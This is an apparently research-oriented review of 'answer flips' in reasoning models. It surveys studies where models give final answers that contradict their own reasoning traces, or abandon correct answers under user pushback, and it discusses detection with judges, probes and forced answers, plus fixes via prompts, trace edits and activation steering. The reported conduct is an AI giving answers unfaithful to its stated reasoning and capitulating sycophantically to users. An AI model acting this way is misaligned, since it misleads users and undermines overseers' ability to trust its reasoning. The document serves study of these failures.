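# Preventing answer flips in reasoning models with prompts, trace edits and activation steering

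## What an answer flip is and where one can intervene

A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, is a large language model trained to write out its working before it gives a final answer. This working is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, and it is usually much longer than the answer. An answer flip occurs when the model changes an answer it had already reached, either within one response or between two turns of a conversation. Some flips correct a mistake, but others replace a right answer with a wrong one. Much recent work looks for ways to prevent the second kind without retraining the model.

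### How a trace turns into an answer

The model generates text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and all the tokens written so far, and a sampling rule picks one:

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The chosen token joins the text and the calculation runs again. The same procedure produces both the trace and the answer. Writing z for the finished trace and a for the answer, the probability of the whole response splits into two factors:

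P(z, a | x) = P(z | x) · P(a | x, z)

The trace shifts the probabilities of the answer tokens, often by a great deal, but nothing in the generation procedure forces the answer to agree with it. A model that reconsiders can only add text, so an abandoned answer stays in the context with its replacement and continues to influence what follows.

### Two forms of flip

In a trace-answer mismatch, the trace ends with one answer but the model gives another as its final answer. The flip occurs in the factor P(a | x, z). In mid-trace abandonment, the model reaches one answer in the trace, reconsiders, and settles on a different one, which it then gives as its final answer. Here the flip occurs within z, and the final answer is consistent with the trace. A remedy for one form may therefore do nothing for the other. For example, making the final answer follow the trace would fix a mismatch but not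 affect an abandonment.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) documented a case where a model's final answer contradicted its reasoning. They gave a range of models pairs of reversed yes/no questions (is place A south of place B, and is B south of A?), told them to think step by step before answering, and drew ten responses to each question. In one response, Gemini 1.5 Pro placed the Syrian village of Deir Huwayt at 33.45°N and the nearby Qabu Shamsiyah at 33.58°N, concluded that Deir Huwayt is farther south, and then answered "NO". On one of the two questions it gave the wrong answer seven times out of ten, too often to attribute to chance in sampling, and each time its reasoning was correct up to the final yes or no.

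The appendix probably swaps the labels of two questions. It lists this response under the question of whether Qabu Shamsiyah lies south of Deir Huwayt, but the coordinates imply that "no" is the correct answer to that question. The response is a mismatch only as an answer to the reverse question.

A later version of the study covers 15 models and 4,834 question pairs, and uses a language model as a judge to label the patterns in each "unfaithful" pair. A pair is unfaithful, roughly, if the model does much worse on one question than on its reverse and the errors match its general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. The judge labeled "answer flipping" in 67.5% of the unfaithful pairs from Claude 3.5 Haiku (95% confidence interval 62.8 to 72.2) and in 7.7% of those from DeepSeek R1 (0 to 22.2).

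The flipping rates are shares of unfaithful pairs only. Of the 4,834 pairs, just 7.42% were unfaithful for Haiku (about 359) and 0.37% for R1 (about 18). Flipping therefore appears in about 5% of all Haiku's pairs and about 0.03% of R1's, or one or two pairs. These percentages count pairs, each with twenty responses, so they don't measure how often a single response flips.

The flip label is unreliable. On 227 pairs that two of the researchers had annotated by hand, the judge caught nearly all the flips they had marked (recall 0.951), but they had marked only about half of the pairs it flagged (precision 0.523). On review, several of the disputed cases turned out to be real flips that the annotators had missed. The 67.5% figure is therefore probably too high, by an unknown amount. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations behind those in use in late 2026. The study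 is good evidence that mismatches occur on ordinary questions, but weak evidence of how often they occur now.

Some cases are borderline. Asked whether Belknap County, New Hampshire, lies west of Newport County, Rhode Island, Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed Belknap west of Rhode Island's eastern coast, then answered no without comparing the two counties. Arcuschin and colleagues treat this as a subtler kind of flip, which they found in five of ten responses. But the trace never states a conclusion, so someone has to infer one before the answer can contradict it. The section on detection covers how to classify such cases.

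### With and without a user's pressure

Either form can arise spontaneously, as the Gemini mismatch did, or under pressure from a user who objects to an answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied the second situation in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*. They challenged models for eight rounds with doubt, appeals to experts and suggested wrong answers, but never with new evidence. In one exchange, Qwen3-32B was answering a multiple-choice question about where tonsillar tissue is found. After a single "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options again in its trace and correctly concluded C, but then answered D.

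This mismatch was common under their protocol. On 700 general-knowledge questions, when Qwen3-32B first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its trace still concluded the right answer in 50.7% of cases. With thinking mode off, that share fell to 12.8%, but the model flipped more often (30.1% of the time, against 12.0% with thinking on).

*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model abandoning a correct answer mid-trace with no user involved. On a combinatorics problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1-32B had the correct count, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens it had written "Wait", raised the possibility of overcounting, adjusted the boundary cases and arrived at 198. The researchers read 80 randomly chosen changes from right to wrong and classed 54 as explicit reconsideration of this sort. In another 16,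 the model tried a valid alternative method but made a mistake carrying it out.

The answer changes in this experiment were "spontaneous" only in the sense that no user pushed for them. The experimenters lengthened traces by appending "Wait" whenever the model was about to finish. They also checked 312 traces that ran past 8,000 tokens without this intervention and found a similar balance of good and bad changes, so the pattern does not seem to be an artefact of the method.

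*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gives an arithmetic example of abandonment under pressure in a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model was asked whether a variable would be smaller or larger than 93.5 after 54 rounds of a short program. The true value is 87. The model calculated 93 and answered "smaller", which is the right answer from a wrong calculation. It kept this answer when a neutral request asked it to state its final answer. When the request began by saying that the user was fairly confident the answer was wrong, the model redid the last rounds, got 94 and answered "larger". The new answer matches the new working, so this is an abandonment spread over two turns.

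### Four places to act

If the model's weights are fixed, an intervention can affect the next token only by changing the prompt, the text written so far, the internal state the model computes from both, or the output probabilities.

**Changing the prompt** x changes what every later token is conditioned on, in both the trace and the answer. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models. In the arithmetic example, a single line had a large effect, though a harmful one. A prompt change also affects every response, including the large majority that would not have flipped.

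**The text of the trace.** Each token depends on the ones before it, so anyone who controls the generation can cut, add or rewrite part of z and let the model continue from there. The appended "Wait" is one such edit. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tested a harsher one on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At 90 points where the model already had the right answer, the researchers inserted a sentence that announced an error and gave a wrong value as the correct one. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, the model gave the planted value in 64.4% of cases and the right one in 32.2%.

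So text in the trace can change an answer, but the answer may not have depended on the model's own trace. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), replacing the trace with dots changed the answer at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Substituting an incorrect trace changed answers much more often, including more than half of every model's answers on one task, spotting anachronisms. This suggests that it is easy to write an error into a trace that changes the answer, while deleting a faulty passage may do little if the answer never depended on it.

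**Activations** are the internal numbers the model computes as it turns the text into probabilities. An experimenter with access to the weights can alter these numbers while the model runs.

The last opportunity to intervene comes after the trace is complete, when one can read or override the probabilities of the possible answer tokens. Li and colleagues read these probabilities for Qwen3-32B at the position just after the trace. In 84% of the cases where a correct trace preceded a wrong answer, the correct letter was the most probable next token, and its average probability was 0.82. They do not establish what changed the answer between that position and the printed answer.

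To repair mismatches, they tried regenerating the answer to match the trace, but this broke more answers than it fixed on both multiple-choice datasets. They attribute this to traces that contain both the right option and the user's wrong one after several rounds of pressure. Even if this repair worked, it would apply only to mismatches. After an abandonment, the trace and the answer agree, so overriding the answer would require an independent reason to prefer the earlier one.

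### Activations and the steering formula

These models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every token position, each layer receives a list of numbers, computes something from it and adds the result back to the list. The lists of numbers are called activations, and the running list that passes from layer to layer is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the current position into probabilities for the next token. A change to the residual stream partway up the stack therefore passes through all the remaining layers before it affects the output.

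Activation steering makes such a change by simple addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, a vector with perhaps a few thousand entries. The steering direction v is a fixed vector of the same size. The number α sets the strength and sign of the addition, so zero has no effect and a negative value steers in the opposite direction. The result h′ replaces h, and the remaining layers use it as their input. The weights do not change, so removing the addition restores the original model. Researchers commonly obtain v by subtracting the average activations on one set of examples from the average on a contrasting set, as the section on steering explains in detail.

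The formula leaves several choices open, including where and how often to add the vector. *VIAS* (2026), a method for steering towards several values at once, describes adding it at every generation step. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect steering, adds it only at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Even a single addition can have lasting effects, because any token it changes becomes context for all later tokens.

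Steering moves the activations by α times the length of v, so α alone does not determine how far they move. With a vector of length 5, α = 2 moves the activations as far as α = 10 does with a vector of length 1. *Steering Awareness* keeps its vectors at the length the subtraction produces, so its values of α are not comparable with those from a study that rescales them.

*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect of a fixed steering vector on the output depends on the state it is added to and on what the later layers compute from the sum. A direction that suppresses a pointless recheck in one trace might do nothing in another, or might suppress a recheck that would have found a real error.

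### Why stopping every flip is the wrong goal

In the accuracy curve from Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 28.2% on 60 AIME problems when it had to answer after 500 tokens and 55.8% after 12,000. Freezing its answer at 500 tokens would have prevented every later flip but lost about half the achievable score. From 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 0.9 points to 54.9%. That drop is the harm an intervention might recover, and it equals about half a problem out of 60.

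Their tally of individual changes shows the same pattern. Useful corrections outnumber harmful flips by 142 to 31 at the 1,000-token mark, but harmful flips lead by 83 to 11 at 16,000. The paper describes these as cumulative counts from each mark onwards. That cannot be right, because harmful flips rise from 31 to 83, and such a count could not rise as the starting point moves later. The direction of the shift is therefore more trustworthy than the numbers. The shift also comes later on harder problems. In their data, harmful changes begin to dominate at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on hard ones.

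Harmful flips can also be so rare that intervening on every trace has little benefit. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, 1% to 4% of traces had a right answer early and ended on a wrong one, across several definitions of the final answer. The other traces, at least 96%, had no harmful flip to prevent, so intervening on them could only waste effort or do damage.

Many answer flips also reverse on their own. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) interrupted traces at successive steps and forced an answer each time. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, it found about three flips per trace that reverted within a few steps. A method that reacted to every flip would spend most of its time on changes that would have reverted anyway.

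*Know When to Stop* (2026) has a more sensible target. It aims to discourage reflection that ends in wrong answers while preserving reflection that repairs them. The two are hard to tell apart while the model is still writing. Incorrect traces contain more unproductive self-doubt than correct traces of similar length, but hard problems may well cause both the doubt and the error. Flips that look alike can also be harmful or helpful. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* also records Claude Sonnet 4.6 flipping from a wrong answer to the right one, after it had stopped its original derivation partway and guessed. A benchmark's answer key shows which flips were harmful, but there is no key in real use, so a method needs either a gate (a test that decides case by case whether to intervene) or evidence that the errors it prevents outnumber the corrections it blocks.

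## Detecting a flip and locating where it begins

When a right answer turns wrong, the error may be in the reasoning or only in the step from reasoning to answer. Telling these apart requires comparing the printed answer with the conclusion reached in the trace. If the reasoning failed, finding the sentence where it went wrong takes measurements inside the trace and far more compute.

### Recording the trace and the answer separately

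Li and colleagues store the trace and the printed answer separately. A grader compares the printed answer with the answer key. A second language model, the judge, reads only the trace and replies with just the letter of the option the reasoning reaches, or N if there is no clear conclusion. The judge gets the list of valid letters but neither the question nor the key. If it had the question, it might work out the answer itself and report that, which would make a muddled trace look correct.

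Each response with a clear conclusion then falls into one of four cells:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace right** | Both right | Mismatch that loses a right answer |
| **Trace wrong** | Mismatch that happens to help | Both wrong |

The tonsil question, where Qwen3-32B concluded C and answered D, belongs in the top right cell. Li and colleagues call this "unfaithful capitulation". (Their abbreviation FC is a trap for readers. In some passages it means that trace and answer both went wrong, and in the tables it means that both are right.)

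Detecting a mismatch needs no answer key, because it only involves comparing two letters.

The table misses some mismatches between trace and answer. If the correct option is C, a trace that concludes A and an answer of D are both wrong, so the response is counted in the bottom right cell even though the two disagree. Recording the option letters avoids this. The same cell also includes cases where the model abandoned a correct answer mid-trace and cases where it never had one. In a multi-turn test, the answer from the earlier turn separates these two groups. Within a single response, separating them requires checking how the answer developed along the trace.

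Withholding the question also works only if the traces' conclusions are in the same form as the answers. In the Gemini example about two Syrian villages, the trace's conclusion was that one village was farther south, and a judge without the question can't match that to yes or no. One way around this is to use two calls. The first gets the trace without the question and copies out the sentence that contains the conclusion. The second gets only that sentence and the question, and picks the matching option.

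Some traces have no such sentence, as in the Belknap County case. These get an N under the procedure above and should stay out of the mismatch count, since any conclusion would come from the judge. Other traces end on more than one option with no clear preference, such as both A and D. *Beg to Differ* (2025), which examines mismatches between reasoning and answers in several languages, has a separate label for these. A judge without an N option would have to pick one of the options, and half the time the pick would create a false mismatch. Reporting the share of N labels next to the mismatch rate is sensible, because a high share means that the rate depends heavily on how the judge handles unclear cases.

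*TrAC* (2026) describes a check that needs no judge. It appends a cue such as "The final answer is" to the finished trace, has the same model answer again, and compares the new answer with its original answer. In an illustrative example, the trace ends with x − 2 = 8 and the model returns 8. Its second answer is 10, which solves the equation.

The number 10 appears nowhere in that trace, so a strict judge would have to reply N. Having the model answer again measures what it would conclude from the trace, which can differ from what the trace states. This helps when the reasoning is unfinished, but the model may also correct an error, and the correction would look like a mismatch.

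### Nine rounds with user pushback

In the pushback experiment by Li and colleagues, the user asks a question in round 0. In each of the next eight rounds, the user raises a different objection, in shuffled order, and then repeats the question. The whole conversation stays in the context. In five of the objections, the user expresses doubt or displeasure or claims that most people disagree ("Are you sure?" is the mildest). In one, the user claims expertise, and in the other two, the user names a wrong answer, either suggesting it or claiming to agree with it.

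Their main statistic is the share of first flips from right to wrong in which the trace's conclusion is still right. They ran Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on and off, on 700 four-option general-knowledge questions and 700 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark where most questions have ten options.

| Questions and mode | Flip rate | First flips | Trace still right (95% interval) | Flips with trace right, per 100 questions | Flips with trace failed, per 100 questions |
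|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, thinking on | 12.0% | 67 | 50.7% (39–62) | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| General knowledge, thinking off | 30.1% | 179 | 12.8% (9–19) | 3.9 | 26.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, thinking on | 17.5% | 40 | 50.0% (35–65) | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, thinking off | 37.1% | 82 | 14.6% (9–24) | 5.4 | 31.7 |

The last two columns come from multiplying percentages (for example, 12.0% × 50.7% = 6.1%). They assume that the flip rate is a share of the questions the model initially got right, which Li and colleagues don't spell out. The assumption is plausible for general knowledge, where dividing the number of flips by the flip rate gives about 558 such questions (67 / 12.0%) and about 595 (179 / 30.1%). For MMLU-Pro, the same division gives 229 and 221, under a third of the 700 questions. That is surprisingly few, so the MMLU-Pro rows are less trustworthy.

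Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer. Their comparison supports a causal claim because it uses the same model and questions and changes only the thinking mode. But their statistic is the share of flips that have a correct trace, and it rose mostly because flips with a failed trace became rarer. On general knowledge, thinking cut flips with a failed trace from 26.2 to 5.9 per 100 questions, while flips with a correct trace rose by only 2.2.

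That rise is from roughly 23 mismatches to 34. If the two runs are independent samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The MMLU-Pro results also show a rise, but with even smaller counts. So there is strong evidence that reasoning prevents flips in which the trace fails, and much weaker evidence that it produces extra mismatches. Switching thinking off to get rid of mismatches would remove about 2 flips per 100 questions and add about 20.

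Another weakness of the comparison is that the paper doesn't say which text the judge read with thinking off, when the model writes no separate trace. If the judge read an explanation in the visible reply, we would expect a low mismatch rate, because an explanation that accompanies an answer usually agrees with it.

The direction of the effect holds across model sizes. In an earlier version of the experiment, with a fixed order of objections and a different judge, Li and colleagues tested five Qwen3 models. At every size, the share of first flips with a correct trace was higher with thinking on than with it off, from 51% against 37% at 1.7 billion parameters to 82% against 15% at 14 billion. For the 32-billion model it was 69% against 23%. The main experiment put the thinking-on figure for that model at about 50%, so changing the protocol shifted it by almost 20 points.

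When Li and colleagues removed the options and asked for short free-form answers, Qwen3-32B flipped more often (25.4%), and its trace was still right in 55.1% of first flips. Mismatches between trace and answer are therefore not just errors in picking a letter. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the share of first flips with a correct trace fell to 32%, but that is only 8 out of 25. Li and colleagues suggest that the trace and answer rarely differ on arithmetic problems because the answer is the last step of the working.

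The results for other model families rest on few flips. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes its reasoning in a separate channel, had a correct trace in 12 of 14 first flips (85.7%) on general knowledge and 9 of 17 (52.9%) on MMLU-Pro. Gemma-4-31B-it, a Google model, had a correct trace in 4 of 21 (19.0%) and 2 of 9 (22.2%). For Gemma, the researchers turned off the built-in thinking mode and asked for step-by-step reasoning within the reply. They interpret the difference as evidence that mismatches depend on a separate reasoning channel. But the two models also differ in size, training and developer, and their confidence intervals on MMLU-Pro overlap widely (31% to 74% for GPT-OSS, 6% to 55% for Gemma). Running Gemma with its own thinking mode on would be a much better test.

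### How far to trust the judge

Every mismatch in these figures depends on the judge, which was itself a Qwen3-32B model. To check it, Li and colleagues gave 260 traces to GPT-4o with the same prompt. For the 100 traces that were labeled right but followed by a wrong answer, GPT-4o extracted the same letter in 86, replied N in 13 and chose a different letter in one. It never replied N for the 100 responses where both trace and answer were right.

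So the judge rarely reports a conclusion that isn't in the trace, but traces are more ambiguous in mismatches than in correct responses. With thinking on, the mismatch rate falls only from 6.1 to about 5.1 per 100 questions if we count just the cases GPT-4o would confirm (84% on the general-knowledge questions).

A bigger concern is that both judges could make the same error, because both read traces cut to 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words. Reasoning traces are often longer, and if the cut removes the end of a trace, neither judge sees a late switch. A trace that concludes C early and switches to D at the end would then look like a mismatch with an answer of D, when it is really an abandonment. Rerunning the judge on the last 6,000 characters would reveal such errors, which agreement between the judges can't.

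*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used a signal from inside the model to identify reasoning steps written after the model had already settled on its answer. Three language models that saw only the text agreed well with each other (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but they put 82% of the inspected cases in a different category from the internal signal. This is less worrying for the two-by-two table, because what a trace concludes can be judged from its text. It would matter more if someone used a text judge to decide when the model had settled on an answer.

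### What the model was about to answer

Li and colleagues read the letter probabilities just after Qwen3-32B's trace, which helps show where a mismatch arises. They describe probing 12,600 responses, each with a short answer prefix added, but the 84% mentioned earlier is 67 of 80 mismatches.

The comparison cells make this result less striking. When the trace and answer were both right, the right letter ranked first in 98.0% of 200 cases. When the trace was wrong but the answer was right, it ranked first in 1.5% of 197. So in both kinds of mismatch, the probabilities after the trace fit the trace better than the answer the model then printed. This independently supports the judge's labels, but it is not good evidence that the model had any further knowledge of the right answer, because the trace had just stated it.

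Li and colleagues argue that something between these probabilities and the printed letter overrides the right answer. But the same preceding text gives the same next-token probabilities, so either the text before the printed letter differed from the text in the probe, or sampling picked a less likely letter.

The more obvious explanation is that the probe's answer and the model's final answer follow different text. After the trace ends, the model may write several sentences of visible reply before it names a letter. It might acknowledge the user's objection, go through the options again or discuss the answer the user suggested. These sentences become context for the letter, but a probe that jumps straight to the answer skips them. The harm was concentrated where the user had named a wrong option, which fits this explanation because a reply that discusses the user's suggestion is likely to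 repeat its letter.

One result counts against intervening text as the explanation. The researchers repeated the probe with four prefixes, including one that the model had generated naturally, and the right letter still came first in 84% to 91% of mismatches. This rules out the explanation only if the natural prefix contained everything the model wrote before the letter. The paper doesn't specify whether it did or whether it was only a typical opening phrase.

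Chance could also contribute to the mismatches. At the average probability of 0.82 reported earlier, ordinary sampling would miss the right letter in about 18% of draws. The mismatch cell contains only responses with a wrong answer, so it collects those draws.

Two tests that need little compute would help separate these explanations. The first is to record the letter probabilities at every token from the end of the trace to the printed answer and see where they shift. The second is to regenerate the reply a hundred times from the same trace. If the wrong letter appears in most replies, the flip is systematic, and if it appears in only a few, the flip was mostly chance. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, especially since regenerating the answer to match the trace did more harm than good.

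### Forcing an answer after each sentence

For an abandonment, the place to look is inside the trace. The basic tool is a forced answer: stop the trace partway, close the reasoning section, add the start of an answer and see what the model puts next. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, the researchers did this after every sentence. For a trace with n sentences, this gives a sequence of answers

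A₀, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ

where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning at all. For multiple-choice questions they recorded the most probable option at each point. For numeric questions they kept only problems whose answer is a single token, so the method as they used it doesn't cover long answers.

A switch occurs wherever the forced answer Aᵢ differs from Aᵢ₊₁. If the sequence settles on the right answer and then moves to a wrong one for good, the trace contains a harmful abandonment, roughly at the last switch.

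Raw sequences are noisy because they include transient flips, which the researchers define as changes that last at most three sentences before the earlier answer returns. Their average of about three per trace combines multiple-choice questions, where the mean across six model settings was about 1.6, and numeric questions, where it was 4.6. For Qwen3-4B on problems from AIME 2026, the mean was 7.1.

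To filter these out, they accept a new answer only after it has held for k sentences in a row. For Qwen3-4B, this cut the average number of switches from 3.59 to 0.61 on multiple-choice questions and from 14.3 to 2.1 on AIME. Most apparent switches therefore didn't last. The filter uses only past sentences, so it can run while the model is still writing.

The filter has two drawbacks. It reports each change k − 1 sentences late, and it misses any change in the last k − 1 sentences. Late changes are among the most important cases, so the raw sequence at the end of the trace should be checked separately. The filter's definition also doesn't quite match the definition of a transient flip. With k = 3 in both, a detour of exactly three sentences counts as transient but passes the filter if the answer stays the same throughout, so the filter needs k = 4 to remove every transient flip.

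It is better to keep the probability of each option than just the top answer. If two options have probabilities of 51% and 49%, a trivial change in wording can swap them, and the sequence of top answers will show a switch even though the probabilities barely changed.

Forced answers also catch changes that the text doesn't show yet. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared forced answering with two other ways of predicting the final answer from a partial trace, using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. One was a probe, a small classifier trained to read the answer from the model's activations. The other was a monitor, a language model that read the partial trace and could decline to name an answer. On questions that mostly test recall, forced answers and probes predicted the final answer long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the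 three methods improved at more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Reading the text alone will therefore place some flips too late, mostly on easier questions.

The probe doesn't interrupt the model, but it needs activations from the whole partial trace. Simple probes that used one token's activations performed close to chance, while a version that pooled activations across many tokens worked. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes to predict the model's final answer, whether right or wrong. If a trace has a late harmful flip, a probe that correctly detects the earlier answer is scored as wrong, so high accuracy on ordinary traces doesn't show that a probe is good at finding flips.

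Searching for words like "Wait" takes even less compute and can flag responses to inspect, but it doesn't reliably show where the answer changed. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed a large shift. Their results were inconsistent on whether the words and the shift came at the same step.

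### Resampling from each sentence

A forced answer shows what the model would say if it had to stop, but not what it would answer if it kept reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, for example, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits with four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. At sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually led to the right answer, 19.

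Forcing an answer at sentence 13 doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has only started a calculation there and has to continue before the effect can be detected. Bogdan and colleagues cut the trace before a sentence, generated 100 complete continuations, and did the same with the sentence kept in place. In this trace, expected accuracy declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped when sentence 13 was included. Sentence 13 was a useful correction, but the same procedure also finds sentences that turn the model toward a wrong answer.

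They measure the effect of a sentence by how much it changes the distribution of final answers. If p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without the original sentence, and q(a) is the share with it, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) · log [p(a) / q(a)]

This is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A model that regenerates a sentence often writes nearly the same one again, and such cases show little about the original sentence's effect. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only continuations whose replacement sentence differs enough in meaning, which they measure by using a model to convert the sentences into vectors and comparing them. They call the resulting measure counterfactual importance. The estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements pass this filter.

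Calculations had the largest effect when measured by forced answers, but planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, had the largest counterfactual importance. The difference makes sense if a plan largely determines which calculations follow. It suggests trying to prevent flips by intervening on the sentence that starts a new line of reasoning, which may come well before the sentence where the wrong answer appears.

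However, this evidence comes from only 20 traces on ten math problems, which the researchers chose because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. A single sentence is most likely to change the outcome on problems like these, so the effects may be smaller on questions the model nearly always gets right. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed a similar pattern on the same questions.

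The divergence also doesn't show whether a sentence raises or lowers accuracy. With only two possible answers, a sentence that lowers accuracy from 80% to 40% scores 0.33, and one that raises it from 40% to 80% scores 0.38. Finding harmful flips therefore requires a signed measure. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) uses the accuracy of continuations without the sentence minus the accuracy of those with it, so a positive value means that the sentence lowers accuracy.

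Duszenko applied this to four small reasoning models whose users suggested wrong answers to science questions. In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village and suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation" as the answer to a question about plate boundaries. The model started off correctly, but in its fifth sentence it mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's answer. The log odds of the right answer versus the user's answer fell from +5.4 to −2.4. If these are natural logs, the odds went from about 220 to 1 for the right answer to 11 to 1 against it.

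The study counts a sentence as an anchor if it shifts accuracy by at least 50 points, measured with 20 continuations per position. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 87% of the 101 traces that gave in to the user contained such a sentence, and harmful anchors clustered between 5% and 15% of the way through the trace. That would be a convenient place to intervene, but the counts are hard to reconcile with the definition. Duszenko reports 1,462 harmful anchors, or nearly 17 for each trace that had any. The shifts along a trace add up to the accuracy at the start minus the accuracy at the end, which can't exceed 100 points, so 17 falls of 50 points would require accuracy to recover almost as many times. Perhaps the actual calculation differed from the published formula. This might affect the clustering result, but not the tsunami example.

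### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model writes a 12-sentence trace for a counting problem with options A to D and answers D, but the correct answer is B. The table gives the forced answer after each sentence, the same sequence filtered with k = 3, and how many of 100 continuations end in B.

| After sentence | Forced answer | Filtered answer | Continuations ending in B |
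|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | 64 |
| 1 | B | C | 70 |
| 2 | B | C | 74 |
| 3 | B | B | 78 |
| 4 | D | B | 77 |
| 5 | B | B | 82 |
| 6 | B | B | 80 |
| 7 | B | B | 44 |
| 8 | B | B | 40 |
| 9 | D | B | 12 |
| 10 | D | B | 9 |
| 11 | D | D | 6 |
| 12 | D | D | 3 |

The judge reads the trace and reports D, which matches the printed answer, so the response goes into the "both wrong" cell. That label is incomplete, because the forced answers show that the model would have answered B at most of the points up to sentence 8.

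The raw sequence has four switches. The brief change at sentence 4 is a transient flip. Suppose that sentence mentions D only to reject it. The filter removes the change, and the continuations confirm it had no effect, since 77 and 78 are the same within sampling error. The lasting change from B to D comes at sentence 9, though the filter doesn't report it until sentence 11.

The flip begins earlier, at sentence 7, where the reasoning raises doubt about whether the order of the items matters and the number of continuations ending in B drops from 80 to 44. The forced answer stays at B because the model hasn't recalculated anything yet. By sentence 9 it has a new total that matches D, and the number falls again, from 40 to 12. An edit at sentence 7 would target the doubt that led to the flip, before many of the continuations have moved away from B. Neither drop reaches a 50-point threshold,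 so a search for single decisive sentences would miss this flip.

### The cost of locating a flip

With 100 continuations, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 7 points. The 36-point drop at sentence 7 is far larger than that. With 20 continuations, the standard error of the difference is about 16 points, so only large changes can be detected.

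The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Resampling every sentence 100 times would take 14,400 continuations per trace, or about 30 million tokens if continuations cover an average of half the trace. Forcing answers takes only 145 very short completions per trace. It makes sense to run forced answers on every trace and resample only those that show a lasting harmful change.

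Resampling can also start coarse. Testing every tenth sentence, then every sentence in the worst stretch, takes about 2,500 continuations instead of 14,400. The search should include sentences well before the point where the forced answer changes, as the base-16 example shows. A coarse search can miss a fall and recovery between two test points, but that matters less for a flip that lasts to the end.

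AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), removes one sentence at a time and, without generating new text, measures how much less probable the rest of the original response becomes. It then fits a linear model that scores each earlier sentence's influence on each later one. One run scores every pair and takes about as many passes through the model as there are sentences in the question and response combined.

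On GSM8K, removing the sentences that AttriCoT ranked highest lowered the probability of later text more than removing those picked by a masking method, also from *Thought Anchors*. The advantage over the better version of that method ranged from 3% to 19% across four models. Wei and colleagues didn't compare AttriCoT with resampling, which measures something different. AttriCoT can show that the wrong answer in a particular trace depended heavily on the sentence about ordering, but not whether the model would have reached the right answer without it. Removing one sentence at a time also understates the influence of any reason the trace gives twice, because the other copy still supports the conclusion. The researchers tested a variant that also removes pairs of sentences, but it doubled the computation and improved scores only slightly.

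## Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest intervention to try, but there is little evidence that it prevents flips. Researchers have mostly tested whether an instruction stops a model from giving in to a user. We found no tests of whether one stops a model from abandoning its answer spontaneously partway through its reasoning trace.

Research on user pressure grew out of experiments that asked earlier chat models "Are you sure?" Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, credits Laban and colleagues with showing in 2023 that models often drop right answers when challenged, and that the wording of the challenge matters. Most of those experiments counted the right answers that models abandoned but not the wrong answers they corrected, which makes any instruction that discourages change look better than it is.

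### Five changes to try

The wordings in this table are illustrations, not tested prompts.

| Change | Example | Flip it might prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a reason to change | "Keep an answer you have derived unless you find a specific error or get new information." | Abandonment, and mismatches under pressure |
| Restate the conclusion | "Just before you answer, state the conclusion your reasoning reached." | Mismatch |
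| Fix the answer format | "Begin your reply with the letter of your answer." | Mismatch |
| Repeat the question | The original question and options, pasted in after the user's objection | Either form, under pressure |
| Start the trace with an instruction | "I should keep my answer unless I find a specific error." | Mainly abandonment |

### Demanding persistence or demanding a reason

An instruction to keep an answer can be strict or conditional:

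- **Persistence:** "Once you have worked out an answer, keep it, even if the user disagrees."
- **Reason:** "If the user disagrees, check your work. Change your answer only if you find a specific error or the user gives new information, and say what it was."

In both cases, the instruction is in the context when the model might concede, and it should make conceding less likely. If the model is right and the objection has no substance, both should give the same result.

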